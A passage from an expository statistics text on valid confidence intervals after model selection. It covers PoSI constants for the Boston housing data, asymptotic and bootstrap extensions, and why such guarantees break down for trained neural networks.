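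R Observatory's page *PoSI* (2020) lists version 1.1, from November 2020, as the package's latest release, and the package still passed all the checks of R's public archive in 2026. Kuchibhotla and colleagues describe a method for simultaneous inference in linear regression that also avoids the enumeration. Its computing time grows with the square of p instead of exponentially, but it produces different confidence regions, not PoSI intervals with a smaller K.

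### The Boston housing intervals

The Boston data have only 13 predictors, so computing K takes about five seconds. Kuchibhotla and colleagues report a 95% value of 3.591, and the package manual gives 3.593, a difference due to simulation error. Both values treat the noise level as known. Estimating it from the 506 census tracts adds roughly 0.02.

In the manual's example, an analyst chooses five predictors, including the average number of rooms. The slope for rooms is 4.16, or $4,160 per room, with a standard error of 0.41.

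| Method | Multiplier | Width relative to 1.96 | Interval for the slope of rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.960 | 1.00 | 3.36 to 4.96 |
| PoSI | 3.591 | 1.83 | 2.69 to 5.63 |
| Scheffé | 4.729 | 2.41 | 2.22 to 6.10 |
| Bonferroni | 4.904 | 2.50 | 2.15 to 6.17 |

The manual uses the standard error from the five-predictor regression. To keep the exact guarantee, an analyst would first recompute that standard error with the noise estimate from the regression on all 13 predictors.

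The slope for rooms is clearly positive in every row, but weaker effects can lose their significance. Under PoSI, a slope found after a search is significant only if its ordinary p-value is below about 0.0003, instead of 0.05. Interval width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so an analyst would need about 3.4 times as many tracts, some 1,700 instead of 506, to make a PoSI interval as narrow as the ordinary one is now.

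The constant is still small for the 53,248 slopes that PoSI protects, since Bonferroni would reach 3.59 with only about 150. If the analyst promised to use no more than three predictors, Bonferroni over the remaining 1,027 coefficients would give 4.06, which is more than PoSI needs for all of them. The t-ratios of one predictor in similar submodels are nearly equal, so protecting the others along with one barely raises the constant. Orthogonal predictors would give the smallest possible constant, 2.88, and the Boston value lies somewhat less than halfway from there to the Scheffé upper bound.

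PoSI widens the intervals by a smaller percentage at higher confidence levels. At 99%, the PoSI constant is 4.075 and the ordinary multiplier is 2.576, so the intervals are 58% wider, compared with 83% wider at 95%. These figures all depend on the noise being normal with equal variance. When Kuchibhotla and colleagues replaced that assumption with a bootstrap, the 95% constant for the same data rose to 4.624.

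## Extending the method beyond normal errors and fixed predictors

The proof behind PoSI requires only that the selected submodel be on the list. The analyst needs normal noise, equal variances and fixed predictors later, to calculate the multiplier K. Extending the method therefore requires a multiplier that bounds all the errors at once without those assumptions. The extensions use large-sample approximations to find one, so they guarantee coverage of at least 95% only in the limit as the sample grows, whereas the original guarantee holds at every sample size.

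### Errors that are nearly sums

François Bachoc, David Preinerstorfer and Lukas Steinberger carried out this extension for a fixed, finite list of models in *Uniformly valid confidence intervals post-model-selection*. Their main condition is that the error of every estimate on the list has the form

$$\hat\theta - \theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i + \text{remainder},$$

where $g_i$ depends only on observation i and has mean zero, and the remainder is negligible compared with the spread of the sum. Least squares with fixed predictors has no remainder at all, because the error of a submodel slope is exactly $\sum_i \tilde x_{ij\cdot M}\,\varepsilon_i/\|\tilde x_{j\cdot M}\|^2$. The noise no longer has to be normal, because a sum of many small independent terms is approximately normal anyway.

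The terms do have to be small. Suppose one predictor equals 1 for a single census tract and 0 for all the others. Its slope depends on one house value, so the noise in that value never averages out, and the error in the slope is no closer to normal with 5,000 tracts than with 500. The theory therefore requires each observation's influence on its own fitted value to shrink to zero as the sample grows.

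Under these conditions the estimation errors are approximately jointly normal. K is then the 95% quantile of the largest absolute value among correlated standard normal variables, one for each coefficient on the list. The coverage guarantee holds uniformly over a wide class of distributions, so it meets the worst-case standard that Kabaila argued for.

### Wrong models and unequal variances

Berk and colleagues needed a noise estimate that is independent of all the estimated slopes, which is hard to find when every model may be wrong. Bachoc, Preinerstorfer and Steinberger proved that if the mean response can be anything, no estimator of the noise variance is accurate uniformly over the possible distributions, because a jagged mean can look like noise.

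Their solution is to overestimate the noise variance. When the noise has equal variance, the selected submodel's residual variance can serve as the estimate. The interval then has the right width if the submodel is correct. If the part of the mean that the submodel misses varies as much as the noise, the interval is about 41% wider than it would be with the true noise level. This largely answers the objection that PoSI requires a trustworthy full model, but only in large samples. The argument assumes that the number of predictors stays fixed while n grows, so overfitting has a negligible effect on the residual variance. The regression with 48 observations and 50 columns of random numbers has far too few observations for this to hold.

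Unequal variances require a different standard error. House values might vary more in tracts with extreme pollution, for example, and those tracts have the most influence on the pollution slope. The ordinary formula averages the noise over all tracts and so understates the slope's error. A "sandwich" estimator, which goes back to work by Friedhelm Eicker in the 1960s, instead weights each tract's squared residual by that tract's influence:

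$$\widehat{\mathrm{SE}}^2 = \frac{\sum_i \tilde x_{ij\cdot M}^2\,\hat e_{i\cdot M}^2}{\|\tilde x_{j\cdot M}\|^4},$$

where $\hat e_{i\cdot M}$ is the residual of observation i in submodel M. In a wrong submodel each residual contains noise plus a fixed error in the mean. Squaring adds the square of that fixed error on average, so this estimate also errs on the high side.

The correlations between the t-ratios now depend on the unknown variances, so the analyst can no longer calculate K from the predictors alone. The upper bound based on the number of dimensions and the number of directions still applies, because with fixed predictors the error in every submodel coefficient is a combination of the same p sums $\sum_i x_{ij}\varepsilon_i$, one for each predictor. For the Boston data, this bound is about 4.3.

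In simulations, these intervals were often shorter than intervals designed for a specific selection method, even in the scenarios the competing methods were built for.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

The same condition covers nonlinear models. In the gadget example, each person either buys or does not, and a straight line can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. Binary regression avoids this by passing the linear combination through an S-shaped curve h, so that the probability of buying is $h(x_i[M]^{T}b)$. Logistic and probit regression use different curves for h.

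If $\pi_i$ is person i's true probability of buying, the target is

$$\beta_{M,h} = \arg\max_b \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\pi_i \log h(x_i[M]^{T}b) + (1-\pi_i)\log\big(1-h(x_i[M]^{T}b)\big)\Big].$$

These are the coefficients that maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, would produce from averaged data. They can exist even if no S-shaped curve describes the true probabilities, but only under some conditions. For instance, if every person over 40 buys and nobody under 40 does, the fitted slope for age grows without limit.

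The analyst may also use the data to choose between the two curves, as long as both are on the list. With age and income as predictors, there are four slopes for one curve and eight for two. The estimates are no longer exact sums because the curves bend, but each curve is almost straight near the target, so the bending contributes only to the remainder.

### Predictors that vary from sample to sample

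Treating the predictor values as fixed is natural in a designed experiment, but in a survey, a new sample would contain people with different ages and incomes. Whether this variation in the predictors matters depends on whether the model is correct.

In the earlier example of fitting a straight line to a mean response of $x^2$, the fitted slope varies between samples even when there is no noise. If x takes the values 0 to 4 equally often, the best line has a slope of 4. A random sample of 100 values of x will contain slightly too many of some values and too few of others, so the fitted slope has a root-mean-square error of about 0.130. The ordinary standard error is about 0.118, which is 9% too small, while the sandwich formula gives the right value. If the mean response were a straight line, an uneven draw of x would not shift the slope away from its target, and the ordinary formula would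 be right.

Kuchibhotla and colleagues, whose 2018 paper proved that post-selection and simultaneous inference are equivalent, allowed random predictors in that paper and did not assume a true model. They target the line that minimises expected squared error over the population, which has a slope of 4 here. The observations need not share one distribution, and some predictors can be fixed while others are random.

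### A region that does not list the submodels

The same paper removes the need to go through every submodel. The idea is that all the least-squares fits come from the same few averages. Let $\hat\Gamma$ hold the average product of each predictor with the response, and let $\hat\Sigma$ hold the average product of each pair of predictors. Write Γ and Σ for their expected values. The estimate and the target in submodel M solve

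$$\hat\Sigma(M)\,\hat\beta_M = \hat\Gamma(M), \qquad \Sigma(M)\,\beta_M = \Gamma(M),$$

where (M) means keeping only the rows and columns that belong to M. Subtracting one equation from the other and rearranging gives

$$\hat\Sigma(M)(\hat\beta_M-\beta_M) = \big[\hat\Gamma(M)-\Gamma(M)\big] - \big[\hat\Sigma(M)-\Sigma(M)\big]\beta_M .$$

Let $D^\Gamma$ be the largest error in any entry of $\hat\Gamma$, and $D^\Sigma$ the largest error in any entry of $\hat\Sigma$. No entry on the right-hand side can exceed $D^\Gamma + D^\Sigma\|\beta_M\|_1$ in absolute value, where $\|\beta_M\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute slopes. This is plain algebra, and it holds in every sample and for every submodel. If $C^\Gamma$ and $C^\Sigma$ are limits that $D^\Gamma$ and $D^\Sigma$ both respect in 95% of samples, then in those samples every target lies in its region

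$$\Big\{\theta : \big\|\hat\Sigma(M)(\hat\beta_M-\theta)\big\|_\infty \le C^\Gamma + C^\Sigma\|\theta\|_1\Big\},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry.

An analyst thus has to control the errors of $2p + p(p-1)/2$ averages instead of $p\,2^{p-1}$ slopes. That means 104 averages instead of 53,248 slopes for the 13 Boston predictors, and 5,150 instead of about $6\times10^{31}$ for 100 predictors. The number of predictors can grow almost exponentially with the sample size, because the largest error among the averages grows only with the square root of $\log p$.

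The analyst finds the two limits with a multiplier bootstrap, which computes the 104 products for each observation, subtracts their averages, multiplies each observation's results by a random normal number, and averages over the observations. The largest entries of the result simulate $D^\Gamma$ and $D^\Sigma$, and the analyst repeats the random draws many times to estimate how large they get.

The drawback is that this method gives one slanted box for all the slopes in the submodel together, whereas PoSI gives a separate interval for each slope. To get an interval for one slope, the analyst has to take the full extent of the box in that direction, which can be very long. The table compares the two methods for two standardised, fixed predictors with a correlation of 0.8 and a known noise level. It gives the distance from the estimate to the end of the interval for the first slope, in multiples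 of $\sigma/\sqrt n$.

| Selected submodel | Ordinary interval | PoSI | Extent of the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| First predictor alone | 1.96 | 2.38 | 2.15 |
| Both predictors | 3.27 | 3.97 | 10.8 |

With one predictor selected, the region is shorter than the PoSI interval, because its size depends on the submodel the analyst selected and not on how many were searched. With both selected, the interval for the single slope is 2.7 times as long as the PoSI interval. The region still has a smaller area than the PoSI rectangle, about 51 against 63, but it is long and thin. Kuchibhotla and colleagues acknowledge that their regions can be very conservative for single slopes. The regions also depend on the units of measurement, so an analyst should standardise the variables first.

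The argument depends on least squares solving linear equations built from the same quantities in every submodel. The paper leaves open whether the argument could work for other estimators.

### Any list of analyses

The 2022 review by Kuchibhotla and colleagues states the problem in a form that covers all these cases. Let Q be the universe of choices open to the analyst, and let q be one of them. Each q comes with a loss function $\ell_q(\theta, Z_i)$, which measures how badly the parameter value θ fits observation $Z_i$. The estimate and the target are

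$$\hat\theta_q = \arg\min_\theta \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_q(\theta, Z_i), \qquad \theta_q = \arg\min_\theta \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n E\big[\ell_q(\theta, Z_i)\big].$$

The estimate minimizes the average loss in the data, and the target minimizes the expected loss. For variable selection, q is a submodel and the loss is squared error. For binary regression, q is a submodel with a curve, and the loss is the negative log-likelihood.

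The formulation also covers the choice of a transformation for the response. The Box–Cox family replaces a positive response y with $(y^\lambda-1)/\lambda$, which tends to log y as λ approaches zero, and analysts often pick λ after looking at residual plots. Here q is the value of λ, and each λ has its own target on its own scale. Unlike PoSI, this formulation lets an analyst take the logarithm of house values because of what the data showed, provided that Q included the logarithm from the start.

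### Uniform asymptotic linear representation

Simultaneous intervals for every q in Q require one main condition. For simplicity, let each $\theta_q$ be a single number. The condition, which the review calls the uniform asymptotic linear representation, is that there are functions $\psi_q$ with

$$\max_{q\in Q}\left|\Psi_q^{-1/2}\Big(\hat\theta_q-\theta_q-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\psi_q(Z_i)\Big)\right| = o_p\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

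The function $\psi_q(Z_i)$ measures how much observation $i$ moves the estimate away from its target, and these effects average zero in expectation. $\Psi_q$ is their average variance, so dividing by its square root puts all the estimates on a common scale. The right-hand side means that the largest remaining error across the universe of models shrinks faster than the sampling error, which is of order $1/\sqrt n$. Each estimate is therefore its target plus an average of $n$ terms, up to an error too small to affect an interval.

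For a submodel slope with random predictors, $\psi_q(Z_i)$ is the adjusted predictor value times the submodel's error for observation $i$, divided by the average squared adjusted predictor value. *A Model Free Perspective for Linear Regression* (Kuchibhotla, Brown and colleagues, 2018) bounds the leftover error for many submodels at once, without assuming a model.

Most common estimators meet the condition when Q contains a single choice. The uniformity requirement makes it demanding, because the leftover error might vanish for each q separately while, at every sample size, some q still has a large error. An analyst who searches for striking results could select that q. Neural networks generally fail to meet this condition.

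If the condition holds, the intervals need a multiplier K that bounds the largest standardised average in 95% of samples. For a fixed finite Q, the ordinary multivariate central limit theorem is enough to find K. If Q grows with the sample or is infinite, finding K requires newer theorems that approximate the maximum directly, without requiring all the averages to be jointly normal in the limit.

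### The bootstrap, step by step

The analyst can estimate K from the data:

1. Draw n observations with replacement from the data. Repeat this B times, for example 1,000.
2. In every resample b, compute the estimate $\hat\theta^{*b}_q$ for every q in Q, not just for the selected one. For each q, use the spread of these estimates around the original $\hat\theta_q$ to estimate the variance:
$$\hat\Psi_q = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big[\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta^{*b}_q-\hat\theta_q)\big]^2 .$$
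3. For each resample, find the largest standardised error over the universe:
$$T^{*b} = \max_{q\in Q}\left|\frac{\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta^{*b}_q-\hat\theta_q)}{\hat\Psi_q^{1/2}}\right| .$$
The 95% quantile of these B maxima is $\hat K$.
4. Report the interval $\hat\theta_q \pm \hat K\sqrt{\hat\Psi_q/n}$ for any q.

This bootstrap approximates only the largest error in the universe of models, which the analyst can estimate without knowing which model will be selected. So it does not use the selection rule, unlike the bootstrap that reruns the selection in each resample.

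Refitting every model in every resample takes a lot of computing time. For the Boston data, 1,000 resamples require about 8.2 million regressions. For time series, where neighbouring observations depend on each other, the analyst has to resample whole blocks of consecutive observations.

The multiplier can vary with q. Rescaling the errors before taking the maximum can shorten the intervals considerably.

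### What the wider intervals cost

Kuchibhotla and colleagues simulated 500 observations of a response and up to 100 predictors, all independent and standard normal. In each data set they picked the predictor most correlated with the response, the first step of forward stepwise selection, and computed ordinary and adjusted intervals for its slope. They repeated this 1,000 times for each number of predictors. Coverage of the ordinary interval fell steadily as the number of predictors rose. At 100 predictors, the adjusted intervals were about 1.7 times as wide as the ordinary ones, close to the factor of 1.77 that normal theory gives for the largest of 100 independent estimates.

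For the Boston data, the bootstrap constant is 4.624 and the PoSI constant is 3.591. With the same standard error, the bootstrap interval is 29% wider than the PoSI interval and 2.4 times as wide as an ordinary one. Kuchibhotla and colleagues do not explain the increase. Unequal variances and skewed house values may contribute, and random predictors probably do too. With fixed predictors, all the estimation errors are combinations of 13 sums, but with random predictors and wrong submodels they are combinations of 104 averages. The t-ratios are then less correlated, so the largest tends to be larger.

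The review applies the method to a submodel with two predictors, the crime rate and whether the tract borders the Charles River. House values are in thousands of dollars, and the ordinary intervals in the table use standard errors derived from the adjusted intervals.

| Predictor | Estimate | Ordinary interval | Adjusted interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rate | −0.41 | −0.54 to −0.27 | −0.72 to −0.10 |
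| Borders the river | 5.58 | 1.6 to 9.6 | −3.9 to 15.0 |

The slope for crime remains clearly negative. The apparent premium of about $5,600 for tracts on the river is no longer distinguishable from zero.

### Infinite universes, fixed in advance

The universe can be infinite if it is simple enough. Scheffé's constant is finite even though it covers infinitely many linear combinations, because neighbouring combinations have nearly the same standardised error. The same is true of the Box–Cox family, where changing λ from 0.50 to 0.51 hardly changes the standardised error. It is therefore enough to run the bootstrap on a grid of λ values that becomes finer as the sample grows.

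Some infinite universes are too complex for the method to work. Suppose the analyst may apply any function to the response, and the response is independent of the only predictor. If no two responses are equal, some function maps each observed response to that observation's predictor value. The regression then fits perfectly, with an estimated slope of 1 and a standard error of zero. The target slope for that function is zero because of the independence, and no finite multiplier can widen the zero-width interval at 1 to include it.

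As with PoSI, the analyst has to fix the universe before exploring the data, whatever its size. If the Boston universe includes all the products of two predictors, there are too many submodels to list, but the region method needs only 4,277 averages. Fixing the universe is harder when each step of the analysis depends on the last. For example, a residual plot may lead the analyst to try a transformation, which leads to adding a new variable, which leads to dropping some observations. Kuchibhotla and colleagues note that the universe can then expand without bound, and they compare the method to writing a protocol and sticking to it. The protocol can be complicated and leave many choices open, but it has to list those choices in advance.

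## Why the guarantee fails for neural networks

A neural network is a regression equation whose predictors are themselves curves fitted to the data. If the network only picks variables for a linear regression, the PoSI guarantee still holds, because the network is just another selection rule. If the analyst reports the network itself, several steps in the argument for the guarantee fail, and the remaining steps give intervals too wide to use.

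### A network that only picks variables

*Selective Inference in Growth Curve Models* (Lei, Zhang and Cao, 2026) analyses repeated measurements, such as yearly test scores, where each person has a starting level and a rate of change. The aim was to find which background characteristics are associated with either. One of the selection methods was modelled on LassoNet, which adds a neural network to a linear equation with a lasso-type penalty. If a predictor's linear coefficient is zero, a constraint sets every connection from that predictor into the network to zero. The fit therefore selects a list of predictors.

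The analyst then fits a linear growth model with the listed predictors and no longer uses the network. The targets are the coefficients of the best linear approximation, as in the method of Berk and colleagues. In simulations with 200 people and 500 candidate predictors, the ordinary 95% intervals had coverage well below 95% when the effects were weak and the predictors nearly uncorrelated. Raising the number of people to 1,000 made the selection more accurate, but coverage remained too low.

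Lei and colleagues correct the intervals in this study with data fission rather than PoSI. They add random noise to the responses to make a copy for selection, and subtract the same noise from the responses to make a second, independent copy for the intervals. If the added noise has the same variance as the noise in the responses, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.77. The analyst must choose the variables using only the selection copy. Lei and colleagues also fix the random seed for the network's training, so that the same responses always lead to the same list of variables.

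PoSI would need neither restriction, but its intervals would be wider. The study's real data are the mathematics scores of 1,309 American students, with 51 candidate predictors that can each affect both the level and the rate. With two intercepts, that makes 104 columns, too many to compute K. If the analyst knew how each student's scores vary together, the Scheffé constant, about 11.3, would be a valid multiplier.

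### The network as the fitted model

The simplest network has one predictor x and H hidden units:

$$f(x;\theta) = b_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{H} b_j \tanh(a_j x + c_j).$$

Each hidden unit is an S-shaped curve. The weight $a_j$ sets its steepness, $c_j$ its position and $b_j$ its height, and θ stands for all 3H + 1 weights. Training searches for weights that make the squared error small. Larger networks take many predictors and pass the output of one layer of units to the next.

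The values of a hidden unit at the n observations form a column called a learned feature. If the analyst fixed every $a_j$ and $c_j$ before seeing the responses, the network would be a linear regression with the H features as ordinary predictors, and PoSI would apply. The guarantee fails because the analyst fits $a_j$ and $c_j$ to the same responses.

### Weights without a unique target

A submodel in linear regression has one set of best coefficients, but a network has many sets of best weights. Swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the curve. So does reversing the signs of $a_j$, $b_j$ and $c_j$ in one unit, because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t). With ten hidden units, every curve comes from at least 10! × 2¹⁰ (about 3.7 billion) different sets of weights.

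These copies are harmless in themselves. The analyst can require every $b_j$ to be positive and list the units in order of steepness, which leaves one copy. Redundant units are a worse problem. Suppose the true mean is 2 tanh(x) and the network has two hidden units. Both of these descriptions are exact:

- One unit reproduces the curve and the other has height zero. The steepness and position of the idle unit can then be anything.
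- Both units equal tanh(x), and their heights add up to 2. The heights can be 1 and 1, or 3 and −1, or 500 and −498.

A confidence interval for the height of one unit has no single true value to cover. Fukumizu (2003), in *Likelihood ratio of unidentifiable models and multilayer neural networks*, cites the general result that the weights are undetermined in this way exactly when a network with fewer hidden units could produce the true function. Analysts rarely know how many hidden units the true function requires, and they usually err on the side of too many.

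If the true mean is not a network of the chosen size, the analyst may not be able to use the best approximation as the target, as Berk and colleagues do, because a best approximation may not exist. For example, the curve 1 − tanh²(x) is the derivative of tanh(x), so two tanh units can approximate it by the difference quotient (tanh(x + h) − tanh(x))/h. The approximation improves as h shrinks, while the heights ±1/h grow without limit. The error can be made arbitrarily small but never zero, because no pair of tanh units equals the curve exactly.

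The analyst can avoid this problem by making inferences about the fitted curve instead of the weights. All the copies give the same curve, so its value f(x₀) at a chosen point can be a sensible target when the weights are not, although the other difficulties remain.

### Singular information

Large-sample theory for curved models rests on the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their true values. Its inverse, divided by n, gives the variances of the estimates. For a network with normal noise it is

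$$I(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,E\big[\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)\,\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)^{T}\big],$$

where the gradient for one hidden unit has the entries

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j} = \tanh(a_jx+c_j),\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = b_j\,x\,\big(1-\tanh^2(a_jx+c_j)\big),\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial c_j} = b_j\big(1-\tanh^2(a_jx+c_j)\big).$$

If $b_j$ is zero, the last two entries are zero and the matrix has rows of zeros. If two units coincide, their entries for $b_j$ are identical and the matrix has two equal rows. Either way the matrix is singular, meaning it has no inverse, so the usual formula gives no standard errors. *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (2025) contrasts this with logistic regression, whose information matrix is invertible whenever the predictor varies. Adding two parameters to logistic regression turns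 it into a small neural network, whose information matrix is not invertible for a wide range of parameter values.

The failure also affects tests. The likelihood ratio compares the best-fitting network with the true function. With normal noise of known variance it is

$$L_n = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big[\sum_{i}\big(Y_i-f_0(x_i)\big)^2 - \min_\theta\sum_{i}\big(Y_i-f(x_i;\theta)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $f_0$ is the true mean. It measures how much noise the network manages to fit. In a regular model with k parameters, twice this quantity follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom in large samples, so it stays near k however much data the analyst collects. Fukumizu proved that it does not settle down when the network has more hidden units than the true function needs. For every number M,

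$$\lim_{n\to\infty} P(L_n \le M) = 0 .$$

If at least two units are redundant, there is also a positive δ such that the probability of $L_n$ exceeding δ log n does not shrink to zero as n grows. In large enough samples, an analyst who used the chi-squared threshold to test whether the extra units are needed would almost always conclude that they are.

In the proof, the extra fit comes from two redundant units that combine into a bump. Two steep S-curves of opposite sign, placed a short distance apart, add up to a function that is nearly constant on one interval and nearly zero elsewhere. The best height for a bump on a given interval depends only on the average noise there. If we cut the range of x into m intervals, the m averages are independent. The two units can place their bump on whichever interval has the most extreme average, which is the winner-of-many problem again. The largest of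 m standard normal values is about $\sqrt{2\log m}$, and since m can grow like a small power of n, $L_n$ grows like log n.

Normal mixtures have the same defect. A mixture of two normal groups can describe, for example, heights in a population made up of two kinds of people. If there is really only one group, the second group's share is zero and its mean can be anything. In 1985 Hartigan published a proof that the likelihood ratio is then unbounded. He conjectured that it grows like log log n, which later authors confirmed. Fukumizu generalized Hartigan's argument, and concludes in an abstract in *Information geometry and its applications* that the degrees of freedom at such a point can be infinite.

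Growth at the rate of log n is slow, and the divergence depends on letting the weights be arbitrarily large. Rynkiewicz (2010), in *Asymptotic law of likelihood ratio for multilayer perceptron models*, ruled that out. If the weights lie within a fixed limit and no hidden unit may be nearly flat or have nearly zero height, the likelihood ratio stays bounded, and

$$2L_n \;\longrightarrow\; \sup_{S}\,\big(\max(W_S,0)\big)^2 ,$$

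where the $W_S$ are infinitely many correlated normal variables, one for each direction in which the network can depart from the truth. With the correct number of units the usual chi-squared theory returns. The bound also means that a criterion like BIC finds the correct number of units with a probability that approaches one.

This result softens Fukumizu's, but it does not give an analyst a PoSI constant. The limit has the right form, a maximum over many normal variables, but the list of directions depends on the unknown true curve. In linear regression, the list depends only on the known predictor values. Rynkiewicz also assumes that the true mean is exactly a network of the chosen kind, while Berk and colleagues did not need such an assumption. Finding the right number of units with high probability does not guarantee coverage either, as the earlier results on BIC for linear regression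 showed.

Some recent work restores the classical theory by adding assumptions. *WTNN* (2025) uses networks to predict the two parameters of the Weibull distribution, a standard model for survival times. To make the information matrix invertible, it assumes, among other things, that a unique true set of weights exists and that the weights behind the two outputs are not proportional to each other. The mathematics is sound, but for a network of the simple kind above, assuming unique weights amounts to assuming that no unit is redundant, and analysts seldom know whether that is true.

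### Learned features as selected predictors

An analyst can apply PoSI to a trained network without interpreting every weight by treating each learned feature as a selected predictor. After training, the analyst regresses the responses on the features by least squares. Each output weight is then a submodel coefficient, with $\tilde h_j$, feature $j$ adjusted for the others, in place of the adjusted predictor. The coefficient's target is unique as long as no feature is an exact linear combination of the others.

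In a trained network, $\tilde h_j$ depends on Y. In a submodel chosen in advance, the t-ratio measures the noise along a fixed direction, but training turns that direction towards the noise. The size of this shift depends on the unknown mean, because noise changes the learned feature less when the signal is strong. The regression tree that Neufeld and colleagues simulated is a simple example, in which the only feature is a step function with a cut-off chosen from the data.

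PoSI accounts for data-dependent directions by taking the maximum over every direction the analyst could have chosen. The same inequality holds for neural networks if the maximum covers every feature that training could have produced. The remaining question is how large that maximum is.

### How large the multiplier becomes

K can stay small even when the list of models is infinite. Suppose the network has one predictor and a single hidden unit so steep that it is a step from one level to another, and the data choose where the step goes. With 1,000 observations the step has 999 possible places, but neighbouring places give almost the same t-ratio. By a standard approximation for such maxima, K is about 3.1 with 100 observations and 3.3 with 1,000, and it grows only like $\sqrt{2\log\log n}$. Fukumizu cites the corresponding result for the likelihood ratio, which is of order log log n when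 a network with one step unit is fitted to data whose true mean is zero. K is similarly manageable for a straight line that bends at one fitted point, or knot, because moving the knot slightly hardly changes the standardized error.

More predictors give the step many more positions. With ten predictors, a step unit divides the observations into two groups by a flat boundary in ten dimensions. A classical formula gives an upper limit of about 2.6 × 10²³ on the number of ways to divide 1,000 points like this. The table gives the multipliers for 1,000 observations and a known noise level. The entries for ten predictors are upper bounds computed from the number of possible directions, using the formulas already used for large PoSI problems.

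| Features the analyst may search | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| One feature fixed in advance | 1.96 |
| One step unit, one predictor | about 3.3 |
| One step unit, ten predictors | at most 10.4 |
| Ten step units, ten predictors | at most about 26 |
| Any direction in 1,000 dimensions | 32.8 |

The last row applies when the features can point in any direction. If no two observations have the same predictor values, a network with enough units in its earlier layers can give a last-layer feature any value at each observation. The list of directions then fills the whole n-dimensional space, so K is the Scheffé constant with d = n. If the noise level is known, K is the square root of the 95% quantile of the chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom. With n = 1,000, the quantile is about 1,075 and K is 32.8, which makes the intervals nearly 17 times as wide as ordinary ones.

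A smaller multiplier would not guarantee coverage, because someone searching for significance could choose the feature that points exactly along the noise. That feature's t-ratio is the length of the noise vector divided by σ, which is about $\sqrt n$, or 31.6 when $n = 1000$.

Collecting more data does not narrow the interval. Its half-width is $K\sigma/\|\tilde h_j\|$, and the feature's length $\|\tilde h_j\|$ grows like $\sqrt n$. The interval would shrink if $K$ were fixed, but here $K$ also grows like $\sqrt n$, so the two cancel. The guarantee is still true but useless, because the interval gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in the feature only to within about one noise standard deviation, whether there are a thousand observations or a million.

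Real training does not explore every direction. It starts from small random weights and often stops early, so the features it produces are probably much smoother than the worst case. A smaller K might therefore be enough for a given architecture and training method. But the analyst would need a proven limit on the features that training can reach, and such limits are hard to establish for the large networks used in practice.

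### The noise estimate

In linear regression, the usual noise estimate comes from the n − p dimensions that the predictors do not span. A network that can reach all n dimensions leaves none. If it fits the data exactly, every residual is zero and so is $\hat\sigma$. The sandwich formula also fails, because it adds up squared residuals. Either estimate would give intervals of zero width.

Even when a network does not fit the data perfectly, its residuals underestimate the noise. Dividing the residual sum of squares by n minus the number of weights, as in linear regression, does not correct this, because the number of weights can exceed n and because fitting a step's position absorbs more noise than fitting its height. In the single-step example, with 1,000 observations and no signal, a step at a fixed place reduces the residual sum of squares by more than 3.84σ² in 5% of samples, while for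 a step at the best-fitting place the corresponding threshold is about 10.9σ².

The large-sample method of Bachoc, Preinerstorfer and Steinberger does not apply here because it assumes a fixed number of predictors. The analyst would need repeated measurements or a reliable estimate from other data.

### The computed fit and the best fit

Least squares has a formula, so any correct program returns the same coefficients, but training a neural network is a search whose result depends on where it starts.

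The squared error of a neural network is generally not a convex (bowl-shaped) function of its weights, because hidden units are interchangeable. Swapping two different hidden units in a best-fitting network gives another best fit. Averaging the two sets of weights makes those units identical, so they act as a single unit and the network usually fits worse. If the error were convex, the average would also be a best fit. The error surface therefore has valleys with higher ground between them, and a search that moves downhill can stop in a valley that is not the deepest.

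Kuchibhotla and colleagues' version of the theory for general models applies to the estimate that minimises the average loss. A training run returns weights that differ from that estimate by an amount that depends on the random seed, the step size and when training stopped. This gap need not shrink faster than the sampling error. Two runs on the same data can predict different values at the same x₀, and an interval that allows only for sampling error does not account for the difference.

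The gap between the trained network and the best-fitting one does no harm when the analyst treats the learned features as selected predictors, because training is then a random selection rule and only the last regression has to be an exact least-squares fit. Within PoSI, the random seed therefore matters less than the size of K, but it matters a great deal for an interval meant to describe the best-fitting network.

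### What remains valid

The central inequality holds for any list of targets fixed in advance, and that list could include networks, but there is no known way to compute the intervals. When a network has redundant units, its estimated weights are not approximately normal, so the uniform asymptotic linear representation does not hold even for one network.

PoSI still applies if the features are frozen, meaning that the analyst did not train them on the present responses. The hidden layers might come from a different data set or have random, untrained weights. The last layer is then a linear regression with known predictors. Suppose an analyst has three networks trained elsewhere, each with 20 features in its last layer. After seeing the responses, the analyst picks one network and keeps some of its features. The features of all three networks span at most 60 dimensions, so the multiplier is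 at most 8.9 and does not grow with n. The analyst can estimate the noise from the remaining dimensions in the usual way.

*Generalized Neural Distributional Regression* (2026) restricts formal inference to the last layer for a related reason. It models an outcome's whole distribution with ordinary regression effects plus a network, and treats only the ordinary effects and the last layer's weights as statistical parameters. The paper attributes the singular information matrix to interchangeable units, but these only create separate copies of the same fit. Redundant units make the matrix singular. The restriction removes most of the undetermined weights, but it does not correct for selection if the same responses trained the earlier layers. The last-layer features then depend on the noise, and standard errors that treat them as given are naive in the same sense as those after stepwise regression.

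### Intervals for the true function

Many users of neural networks care about the true mean response at a given x, or the true probability of a yes-or-no outcome, rather than weights or features. They want an interval for that value around the network's prediction. The value is unique and does not depend on the model. Since a flexible learner can approximate almost any function, one might hope for an interval that is valid without assumptions about the function's shape and narrows as the data accumulate.

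Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved that no such interval exists for yes-or-no outcomes when the predictors vary continuously. Let π(x) be the true probability of a yes at x. Barber required only that, for every possible distribution of the data, the interval contain π(x) for 95% of new cases on average, which is weaker than requiring coverage at each x.

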